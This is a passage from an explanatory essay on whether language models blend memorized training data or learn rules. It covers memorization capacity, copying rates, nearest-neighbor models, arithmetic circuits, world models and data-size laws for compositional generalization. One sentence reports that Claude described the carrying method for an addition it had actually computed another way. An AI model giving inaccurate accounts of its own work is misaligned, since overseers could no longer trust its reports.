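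A learned distance can also contain the rule that blending was supposed to make unnecessary. Networks do adjust which differences between inputs matter. In one of the textbook's demonstrations, adding 784 random numbers to the 784 pixels of each digit lowered a network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Suppose a network turns every whole number into a single feature, which is 1 for primes and 0 for other numbers. Nearest-neighbor prediction on that feature would need only two stored examples to identify every prime. The hard part would be computing the feature, and calling the prediction "interpolation" would not explain how the network did that.

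The reply becomes testable if its defenders specify the surface, or at least its dimension, before they see the model's answers. Sharma and Kaplan said their own theory would be "tautological" for real data without an independent measurement of the dimension. An experiment by Marcus, which Freeborn retells, illustrates how a testable version would work. Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It succeeded on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. Although 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training data never contained a 1 in the last place. Anyone who had chosen binary digits as the measure of distance beforehand could have predicted the failure.

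One version of the reply, that the vectors for individual tokens lie on a smooth surface, has failed a test. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) examined these vectors in language models including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. If they lay on a smooth surface, the neighborhood of each token would have a regular shape. The test rejected that regularity for many tokens, among them "Georgia", "reckless" and "wins". Whole passages might still vary smoothly after a model has processed them, but defenders of the reply would need separate evidence for that.

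### Are trained networks kernel machines?

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Pedro Domingos (2020) offered a mathematical argument for the mechanism claim. Gradient descent trains a model by shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If Domingos is right, a network trained this way in effect stores its training examples and compares each new question with them.

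The argument follows a single training step. A step on one stored example changes the parameters, which also changes the network's answer to every other question. The answer to a new question changes a lot if it depends on the same parameters as the answer to the stored example, and hardly at all if it depends on different ones. Domingos uses this overlap, added up over the whole of training, as the measure of similarity and calls it the path kernel. The final answer is then the untrained network's answer plus a contribution from each training example:

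*f*(*x*) = *b* + *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *a*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ),

where *b* is the untrained network's answer and each *a*ᵢ reflects how strongly the loss on example *i* pushed the network during training.

The equation becomes exact as the training steps become infinitely small. Real steps are larger, but Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) derived an exact version for steps of ordinary size in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*.

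A more serious objection is that the weights *a*ᵢ in Domingos's equation change with the question *x*, as the paper acknowledges. In an ordinary kernel machine, each *a*ᵢ is a fixed number that the machine can store with the example. If the weights may vary freely with the question, we can write any function as a weighted sum over stored examples, including one that has nothing to do with blending. The training history determines Domingos's weights, so they don't vary freely, but that history includes everything the network learned about which questions are alike.

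The equation therefore holds for any network trained in this way, whatever it has learned. If gradient descent produced a network that did column addition perfectly, we could still write its answer to a new sum as contributions from the sums in its training data. Two sums would be similar under the path kernel when the same adding procedure handled both, even if they shared no digits. Domingos's result traces each answer back to the examples that shaped it. To find out whether a network blends those examples or applies a rule it learned from them, we have to look at what it computes when it answers a question.

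## What language models store, and what they compute from it

A trained network that answers without searching documents has only its parameters to work from. If it blends stored text, its parameters must contain that text, so we can start by asking how much text they can hold.

### How much fits in the parameters

Storage is hard to measure because a model can predict a sentence well without having stored it. A high probability for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" may come from that exact sentence or from thousands of others about France. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. If every token is a random pick from 2,048 possibilities, encoding an unfamiliar string takes 11 bits per token. Encoding takes fewer bits with a model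 that has stored part of the string, and the total reduction across all the strings is the amount stored. As the number of strings grew, this total rose and then leveled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for small GPT-style models with up to about 20 million parameters.

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released everything for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model has 32 billion parameters and that its main training stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The web text averages about 4.5 characters per token, so the training text comes to roughly 25 trillion characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, the best possible compression would reduce it to 25 trillion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 115 billion bits. It could therefore store at most about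 1/200 of the text word for word, and only if it stored nothing else.

This calculation assumes that 3.6 bits per parameter still holds for a model more than 1,000 times larger than those Morris and colleagues measured. The figure also depends on the network and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) made the same kind of measurement on another family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would lower the share to about 1/1,000.

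Facts take up much less space than the exact wording of text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on facts in a fixed form, such as a country, the word "capital" and a city, and found that the models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. So a model could be something like Chiang's blurry JPEG, keeping the gist of a great deal of text and the exact wording of a little, though it can't store its whole corpus.

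### How much of the output is copied

We can test whether models answer mainly by stitching stored passages together by looking for those passages in their output. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and three smaller models the openings of unfamiliar texts and compared their continuations with the ones people had written. Short sequences of words were new less often in the models' text than in the human text. In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 2 to 3 percent of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6 percent in the human text. But most sequences of five or more words were new, and beyond six words the models produced new sequences more often than people did. In one model, Transformer-XL, 74 percent of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. In a few cases, however, GPT-2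 copied more than 1,000 words in a row.

Long, exact copies of training data make up a small share of what language models write. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that copies at least 50 tokens long made up 0.2 to 1.4 percent of the output of nine open models. A few famous texts are exceptions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that Llama 3.1 70B, given the opening line of the first Harry Potter book, assigns a very high probability to the exact continuation.

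Language models commonly reproduce shorter passages in everyday use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a short story, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matching passages. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 percent of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. The median for people doing the same kinds of task was zero. Factual explanations overlapped with the web text at least three times as much as creative writing.

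Some of this overlap could be chance, since many cover letters begin in similar ways. To check, Aerni and colleagues had each model write news articles about events from before and after its training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memory accounts for a good part of it.

Current models don't seem to resort to copying a text even when they have probably trained on it. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), several models, including GPT-6-sol, wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The longest passages they shared with the originals were entries in reference lists and a table of dataset statistics.

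Searches for exact wording miss paraphrases, though. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes evidence of a "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces one memory together from many partly overlapping passages. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared passages by meaning in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They searched the full training corpora of the small SmolLM and SmolLM2 models for the closest match to each output, then divided its similarity score by the typical score for new human writing. SmolLM's continuations of human texts scored about the same as human writing. Correct solutions to school math problems were closer to the corpus than correct answers to trick questions, probably because there are fewer ways to write out a short calculation.

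Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers, because nonsense can also be novel, but some of the answers they counted are doubtful. One of their examples of a novel, correct answer is that swallowed gum can block the digestive system, while the reference answer is that it passes through. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) finds that a model's more unusual word sequences often make less sense in context. Novelty therefore isn't good evidence of understanding without a separate check of quality.

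Word-for-word matches with training data don't prove retrieval either. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for the longest and most distinctive exact matches with an Olmo model's answer. In one case, the model had correctly solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one line of the solution in the training data. That line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10. The model may have retrieved it, but a model that had learned the formula would write the same line, because there are few ways to write the formula out. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as the cause of an answer.

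### How exact memories form

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that Pythia models memorize passages and learn general patterns at the same time. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved many versions during training. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. In the model with a billion parameters, the loss on memorized passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1 percent of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted over 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar reached its first plateau at about the same time.

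Eichin and colleagues also studied why models need many repetitions to memorize some passages but not others. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that depends on the text in that step. For passages that occur more than five times in the corpus, training on other text kept partly undoing the memorization, so the model retained them only because they came up again. Memorized passages that occur five times or fewer moved the parameters in directions that other text hardly affected.

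When the researchers set a tiny fraction of the parameters to zero, the model stopped reproducing almost all of the memorized passages, while its loss on the comparison passages barely rose. Exact recall therefore seems to be fairly separate from the rest of what the model does. The sample was small, with 64 memorized passages per model, and the experiment did not test looser memories of gist or style, which the mechanism claim mostly depends on.

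### Systems that look up and blend on purpose

Lookup alone can predict a large share of the next tokens in human-written text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that finds the longest ending of the text so far that also occurs in its corpus, then predicts the next token from what followed it there. The model was right 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a version that could match only the last four tokens.

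Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) added blending in *Generalization through Memorization*. They ran a trained language model over a collection of text and recorded two things at every position: the model's internal vector for the words so far, and the token that came next. These records form the datastore. For a new passage, the system finds the 1,024 records with the closest vectors and gives each a weight of *e*^(−distance), scaled so that the weights sum to one. The total weight of the records that were followed by a given token is that token's nearest-neighbor probability, *p*ₖₙₙ. The system then mixes this with the ordinary model's probability, *p*ₗₘ:

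*p*(token) = λ*p*ₖₙₙ(token) + (1 − λ)*p*ₗₘ(token).

If λ is 0.25, the ordinary model gives a surname a probability of 0.1, and the neighbors give it 0.9, then the mixture gives it 0.3. The neighbors' probabilities are computed like the kernel prediction in the previous section, except that each neighbor adds weight to a token instead of contributing a number to an average.

The table shows how the datastore affected perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next token, so lower is better.

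| Text used to train the model | Text in the datastore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | None | 19.6 |
| 3 billion tokens | None | 15.2 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.7 |

Looking things up in 3 billion tokens thus helped more than training on them, and the gains had not leveled off at that size. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) searched up to 1.4 trillion tokens, using a simpler method that puts the retrieved passages into the model's prompt. Performance on trivia and other factual questions kept improving as the datastore grew. Performance on exams that also require reasoning improved less.

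Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found that mixing in the neighbors made predictions worse for most tokens, but perplexity fell overall because predictions for a minority of tokens became much better. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that nearest-neighbor models did well when recognizing a pattern in the input was enough, but struggled when a question required combining several pieces of information. The models still failed at such questions even when the researchers made sure that the right information was among the neighbors.

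More text therefore helps blending most with names, dates and stock phrases, which means the amount of text the threshold claim requires depends heavily on the kind of question. A nearest-neighbor model can find useful neighbors only because its vectors come from an ordinary language model that has already learned which passages are alike.

### Sums with misleading neighbors

Binary arithmetic is a good test of what a network does when similar training examples don't help. In binary, 1 + 126 is 01111111 and 1 + 127 is 10000000. When the questions are also written in binary, they differ by one digit, but their answers differ in all eight, so blending the answers to similarly written questions gives wrong answers.

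In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small transformer on three-quarters of the 16,384 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 127. Within 50 passes through the data, it was almost perfect on the sums left out of training. They then replaced the correct answers with random ones, so that the network could only memorize. After 1,000 passes, it reproduced only 87.8 percent of its training answers.

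The network could have stored the sums. Its 701,000 parameters can hold about 2.5 million bits, at 3.6 bits each, and all the training answers together come to fewer than 100,000 bits. It learned to add because that was the quicker way to fit the data, so Gwern's account, in which networks learn a rule when they run out of room for examples, can't be the whole explanation here.

Maltoni and Ferrara argue that the network turns the digits into something like the size of each number, adds the sizes, and turns the result back into digits. Numbers of similar size have similar sums, so the network might be interpolating in that internal space. But most of the computation would then be converting to and from that space, which interpolation doesn't explain.

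### Which documents an answer depends on

In a model trained on ordinary text, researchers can estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. They usually use influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would have changed if training had given one document slightly more weight, without retraining the model. Influence functions are a more practical method related to Domingos's path kernel, which also traces answers to training examples.

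In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied it to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero.

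A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers, and many of these documents contained a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. Factual questions shared hardly any influential documents. The mathematical answers also relied less on any single document than the factual answers did.

This is hard to explain if the model solves problems by retrieving similar problems with their answers. It is consistent with the model having learned a method from many demonstrations. But influence functions can't show what form the method takes inside the network, because a loose template that the model fills in would produce the same ranking as a proper procedure. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so the study may have missed some more influential ones.

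### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of features that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others. They then changed some of those features in the original model to check whether the answer changed as expected.

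When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, two paths run side by side:

- **Approximate size.** Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "a sum near 92".
- **Last digit.** A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "a sum ending in 5".

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer.

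The second path is a small lookup table. It needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. The first path supplies the rest of the answer and has to be accurate to within about five. The same last-digit feature also appeared in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, for example, where a store of memorized sums wouldn't be much use, it helped predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal started.

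Levesque's Book B, the pamphlet for column addition, also relied on a small table, and its user still counted as adding because the instructions handled lists of any size. So finding a table inside Claude doesn't show whether Claude understands addition or merely looks up answers. Claude's shortcut gives correct answers to sums the model may never have seen, but there is no sign that it extends to longer numbers as carrying does. The shortcut relies on an estimate accurate to within five, which is much harder to make for a sum in the billions. If the model writes out its work, it can add one column at a time, much as Book B instructs.

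When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the standard method of carrying the one, so a model's own account of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it computed the result. Lindsey and colleagues said circuit tracing gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Changing a feature can show that one path contributes to an answer, but it can't rule out other paths.

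Other researchers have described arithmetic in language models as messier. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced it in Llama 3 8B and other models to a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb. One neuron, for instance, responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the answers in that range more likely. Many of these overlapping rules combined usually single out the answer, which no neuron does alone, and the researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in similar models, in which numbers are represented as points on a spiral and added by something like rotation.

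These descriptions may be compatible, since neurons that read off parts of such a spiral might respond to ranges and last digits. In either case, each piece applies to many sums, including ones that weren't in the training data. This is more than blending stored answers, but it isn't an algorithm that is guaranteed to work for every number.

### Board positions and orbits

Understanding in the working sense can also mean having a model of the subject. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a model in a transformer trained on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The transformer received only lists of moves, such as "C4, E3", not the board or the rules. It learned to choose a legal next move 99.99 percent of the time.

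To rule out memorization, the researchers left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, then tested the network on those games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent. They also trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

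A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal activity until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. The network then made moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. This is the study's strongest evidence because it shows that the network uses something like a board to choose its moves.

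*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a blog post by jylin04 and colleagues, suggests that the network works out the board position with many small rules that each apply to a few squares or moves, instead of one general rule for flipping discs. The same system can therefore contain both an internal model and a bag of heuristics.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how far such models carry over to new questions. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately, then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet. Anyone who had worked out the orbits from Newton's law would find this easy, because the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers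 searched for the formula that best matched them and found a different one for each sample of solar systems, none of which made physical sense.

They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network further to report the whole board, it often gave a wrong position that allowed the same next moves as the right one. The network seemed to track what it needed to predict moves, and the rest less accurately. This qualifies Li and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it. Their experiment showed that a network uses a board-like representation, but didn't show that the representation is complete or easy to apply to another task.

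The orbit experiment shows that near-perfect prediction, even on new examples, doesn't guarantee a rule that carries over to related questions. People sometimes take the result as proof that transformers only fit curves, which goes too far, because predicting a planet's path doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that had learned the ellipses would have a compact rule for positions and still fail the test.

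## Substituting parts of known examples, and the data size at which it works

Blending averages whole stored answers. A machine can get more out of the same data by swapping parts of examples. If two phrases have always led to the same answers, the machine can treat them as interchangeable and apply other answers it has for one phrase to the other.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) precisely defined this method, which they called pattern matching, and calculated how much data it needs. For one family of questions, they wrote the data-size threshold as a formula.

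### Two phrases that prove interchangeable

Suppose every question names a person, a relationship and something to find out, as in "Where was Marie's mother born?" The training data contain these answers and no others:

| | Birthplace | Profession | Instrument | Birth year | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie's mother | Leeds | dentist | cello | | |
| Paul's aunt | Leeds | dentist | | 1961 | Mill Lane |
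| Olga's landlady | | | | 1961 | Mill Lane |
| Nina's father | Leeds | baker | | | |

The first three rows describe the same woman, Rosa, but her name never occurs in the data. No example gives the instrument that Paul's aunt plays. However, the data give a birthplace and a profession for both Marie's mother and Paul's aunt, and both match. We call each match a witness. Two fragments of a question are **functionally equivalent** if they have at least *k* witnesses and their answers never differ. If *k* is 2, the machine may replace "Paul's aunt" with "Marie's mother" and answer "cello".

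Nina's father was also born in Leeds, but his profession doesn't match, and one disagreement is enough to rule out a swap. Olga's landlady has no column in common with Marie's mother but two in common with Paul's aunt, so the machine can go from the landlady to the aunt, then to the mother, and again answer "cello".

To keep track of such chains, Chang and colleagues use a **substitution graph**, which has a point for every possible question and a line between any two questions that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The **coverage** of a dataset is the set of questions we can reach along these lines from a training example. Here, the coverage includes the question about the landlady's instrument, but not the one about Nina's father's instrument or the one about Rosa's shoe size, which no example mentions under any of her descriptions.

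Coverage depends only on the data and on *k*, so a program can compute it before anyone tests a model. Howard's version of the mechanism claim gave no way to tell beforehand which questions lie "outside" the training data. But the definition of coverage so far applies only to questions of a fixed length, and nobody has computed the coverage of ordinary text.

The choice of *k* matters because fragments can agree by accident. Without the entry "baker", a machine that required only one witness would output that Nina's father plays the cello. If there are *n* symbols and the answers are random, two fragments have a 1 in *n* chance of standing for the same thing, and two that don't will still agree on any one question about 1 time in *n*. A match with one witness is therefore wrong about half the time, and a match with two witnesses is wrong only about 1 time in *n*.

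### Where the exponent comes from

Chang and colleagues analyzed a two-step task built like the example. Each question has three symbols. One table maps the first two symbols to a hidden value (Rosa, in the example), and a second table maps the hidden value and the third symbol to the answer. With *n* symbols to choose from, there are *n*³ possible questions.

A question is in-domain if the training data use both of the table entries it needs, though perhaps never together. Chang and colleagues proved that the number of random training examples needed to bring every in-domain question into the coverage grows as

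*n*^*c*, with *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*,

apart from slower-growing factors. They also proved that if *k* is 2 or more, somewhat smaller datasets are too small for some tasks of this kind.

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. With *N* training examples, the probability that any particular question is among them is *p* = *N*/*n*³.

1. Two fragments both occur with a given third symbol with probability *p*². There are *n* third symbols, so the two fragments have about *np*² of them in common on average.
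2. When this average is small, the chance of having *k* in common is roughly (*np*²)^*k*.
3. The *n*² fragments are divided among *n* hidden values, so each fragment has about *n* others that it could match. It can expect to match at least one of them once *n*(*np*²)^*k* reaches 1.
4. Solving for *p* gives *n*^(−0.5 − 0.5/*k*), and multiplying by *n*³ gives *N* = *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*).

The full proof must also show that all fragments with the same hidden value join into one connected group. In random graphs of this type, that happens at almost the same point at which the last isolated fragment is linked to another.

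| Method | Exponent | Examples for 50 symbols | Examples for 100,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, 1 witness | 2 | 2,500 | 10^10 |
| Substitution, 2 witnesses | 2.25 | 6,600 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Substitution, 3 witnesses | 2.33 | 9,200 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Substitution, very many witnesses | 2.5 | 18,000 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Lookup of every question | 3 | 125,000 | 10^15 |

The figures in the table omit constant factors, but substitution still needs a much smaller share of all possible questions than lookup does, and that share shrinks as the number of symbols grows.

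### What trained networks needed

Chang and colleagues tested whether real networks follow this law by training GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on tasks with randomly filled tables. They used 70 percent of the entries in each table for training, which gave about 61,000 possible in-domain questions with 50 symbols.

If one witness per swap were enough, 5,000 training examples would provide a chain of substitutions to every in-domain test question, but in practice one was not enough. In a network trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose much faster on questions with several witnesses than on those with few, which lagged even after very long training. When the researchers varied the dataset's size, the networks went abruptly from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples, about a third of the in-domain questions.

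The researchers then repeated the measurement with up to 200 symbols. They counted a dataset as large enough if the network got 99 percent of unseen in-domain questions right within 100 training passes after mastering its training examples. Some networks generalize only much later, an effect called grokking, so a longer test might give lower numbers. The required dataset size grew with an exponent of 2.26 for two steps and 2.58 for three. Under the theorem, 2.26 corresponds to about two witnesses.

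Larger networks didn't need less data. As networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for two-step tasks and between 2.50 and 2.61 for three-step tasks. For Mamba, a non-transformer network design, Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.00 on the two-step task, at the lower end of what the theorem allows.

The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Chang and colleagues checked that three-quarters of each reported dataset size was too little, so the true minimum could be up to a quarter lower than reported. The number of symbols varied only fourfold, so an error of that size at one end of the range could shift an exponent by about 0.2. They describe the exponents as invariant, but in a variant with two first steps side by side, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the networks grew. The experiments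 still establish fairly well that the data requirement grows faster than *n*² on these tasks and that using a bigger transformer doesn't change this.

Chang and colleagues also examined the networks' internal vectors. Fragments with the same hidden value had similar vectors, which clustered more tightly when the fragments had more witnesses. Replacing these vectors with ones from a different question changed the answer accordingly. The networks had in effect learned to represent Rosa from examples that never name her. Blending examples by surface resemblance could not do this, because "Marie's mother" and "Olga's landlady" have no words in common.

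### Where more examples stop helping

Some test questions depended on a table entry that never occurred in training. On these, accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 50, through 50,000 passes over the data. No method could have done better, because the table was filled randomly and its other entries carry no information about a missing one. More data would help only if they included the missing entry.

Another difficulty arises when one part of a question affects the answer in two ways. In "How old was the president of France in 1985?", the year determines both who the president was, François Mitterrand, and how old he was. "France in 1985" and "France in 1990" both lead to Mitterrand, but swapping them changes the answer because he was five years older in 1990. Chang and colleagues call this **path ambiguity**.

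On random tasks of this shape, networks failed to generalize fully even with 50,000 training examples, nearly the whole in-domain set. Increasing the network to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. One network reached 96 percent accuracy after 36,000 passes, but it represented the hidden value separately for each value of the repeated symbol, as if Mitterrand in 1985 and Mitterrand in 1990 were two people.

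The random tables partly cause this. In the simple two-step task with 50 symbols, each fragment has about 49 others with the same hidden value. Here two fragments must also share the repeated symbol to be swapped, which leaves about one other fragment. Because the second table is random, the answers for 1985 can't help predict those for 1990, so treating the two Mitterrands as one wouldn't help the network. A real president's age goes up by one each year, and a learner that has picked this up can work out one answer from the other.

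Writing out intermediate steps helps with long chains. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to state each hidden value before the answer, the exponent for three steps fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, because each written step is a one-step problem. The exponent can't stay at 1.76 as *n* keeps growing, though, because each random table has *n*² entries and a network can learn an entry only if it appears in the training data. The amount of data required must therefore eventually grow at least as fast as *n*².

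Written steps improved the networks' scores but didn't remove the path problem, and the networks still fell short of the perfect scores they reached on the simple task. This failure is harder to attribute to the task, because once the network has written "Mitterrand", it only needs to combine that name with the year and ignore the country. The networks' internal vectors still mixed the hidden value with the repeated symbol.

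### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is the best-known failure that coverage predicts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time, but given the name, it supplied the right description only 0.1 percent of the time. Rewording each fact 30 times didn't help, and neither did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

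Models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that learning to predict the next token from "A is B" directly rewards predicting B after A, but not A after B. In terms of coverage, "A is B" provides no evidence for any substitution that would produce "B is A".

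A corpus that stated every fact in both directions would avoid this problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that even trillions of tokens don't state every fact both ways, because most facts appear rarely. Their models answered reversed questions much better when also trained on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

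Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether many examples of reversal teach a model the general pattern. They used 20,000 artificial facts and presented all but 200 in both directions. After ordinary next-token training, a small transformer scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Training the model to fill in hidden words instead raised the score to about 100 percent, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the name that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that it had stored them as two separate entries.

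Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly overcame the curse without training on any reversed facts. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, and a billion-parameter model went from almost no correct reversals to 50 percent. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution the model learns, much like the extra push in Reizinger and colleagues' experiment with strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. So a model may be able to answer a question outside the coverage of its training data, and the amount of text isn't the only thing that matters.

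### Unwritten steps in language models

The growth of the exponent from two steps to three implies that the required data rises quickly for longer chains. If each further step adds about 0.3 to the exponent, it multiplies the required data by *n*^0.3, which is about 4 for 100 symbols and 32 for 100,000. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in experiments with two to four unwritten steps, where the training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps.

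Models trained on ordinary text also have difficulty with steps they don't write down. In November 2026, in a later paper of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu reported a test in which seven short sentences give three people's birth years, state that three other people were born in the same years as the first three, and ask for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would get a third of the questions right, and no model reliably did better. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, got about half right without writing anything down, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Most other models stayed near a third with or without the background text.

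The results depend a good deal on which facts the model has to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models couldn't combine two invented facts they had just learned, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A blog post from January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used only real facts, in questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step ones. Models may combine real facts more easily because those facts come up in many contexts and so have many witnesses, but this is a guess, since none of these studies measured coverage.

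Models can also substitute one whole procedure for another. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them, keeping only the vowels, or finding the most common letter. They then tested the models on new sequences, some of which had the same effect as a sequence from training. For example, sorting the letters before finding the most common one doesn't change the answer. Models trained only on final answers scored 70 percent when every test sequence had such an equivalent in the training data, and 4 percent when none did.

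Models that also learned from the intermediate results did far better, scoring almost perfectly on new sequences of the same length. But they too became less accurate when operations appeared in positions that were rare for them in training. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Llama 3 8B further to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved mainly on programs that did the same job as one in the additional training data, though with real programs the researchers couldn't rule out other causes.

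### From 50 symbols to 100,000

Chang and colleagues' law implies that a two-step task with a more realistic 100,000 symbols would need about 6 × 10^11 examples, scaling up from 20,000 examples for 50 symbols with the exponent of 2.26. At four tokens each, that is 2.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text that Alibaba used for Qwen3. A complete lookup table would need 10^15 examples.

This is only an illustration. It extends a trend measured between 50 and 200 symbols by a factor of 500, and it assumes that any two symbols combine to give an arbitrary third. Under that assumption, the first table alone would contain 10 billion unrelated facts. Questions like the one about Marie's mother involve many people but few relationships, and the theorem's general form allows a different number of symbols in each position. For 100,000 people, 100 relationships and 100 things to ask, with two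 witnesses, it gives about 30 million examples, leaving out constant factors. The table above gives 2 × 10^11 for 100,000 symbols in every position.

Real language also has regularities that random tables lack, and a learner can use them to answer questions outside the coverage. Besides substitution, Chang and colleagues list two kinds of generalization that do so, without claiming that the list is complete:

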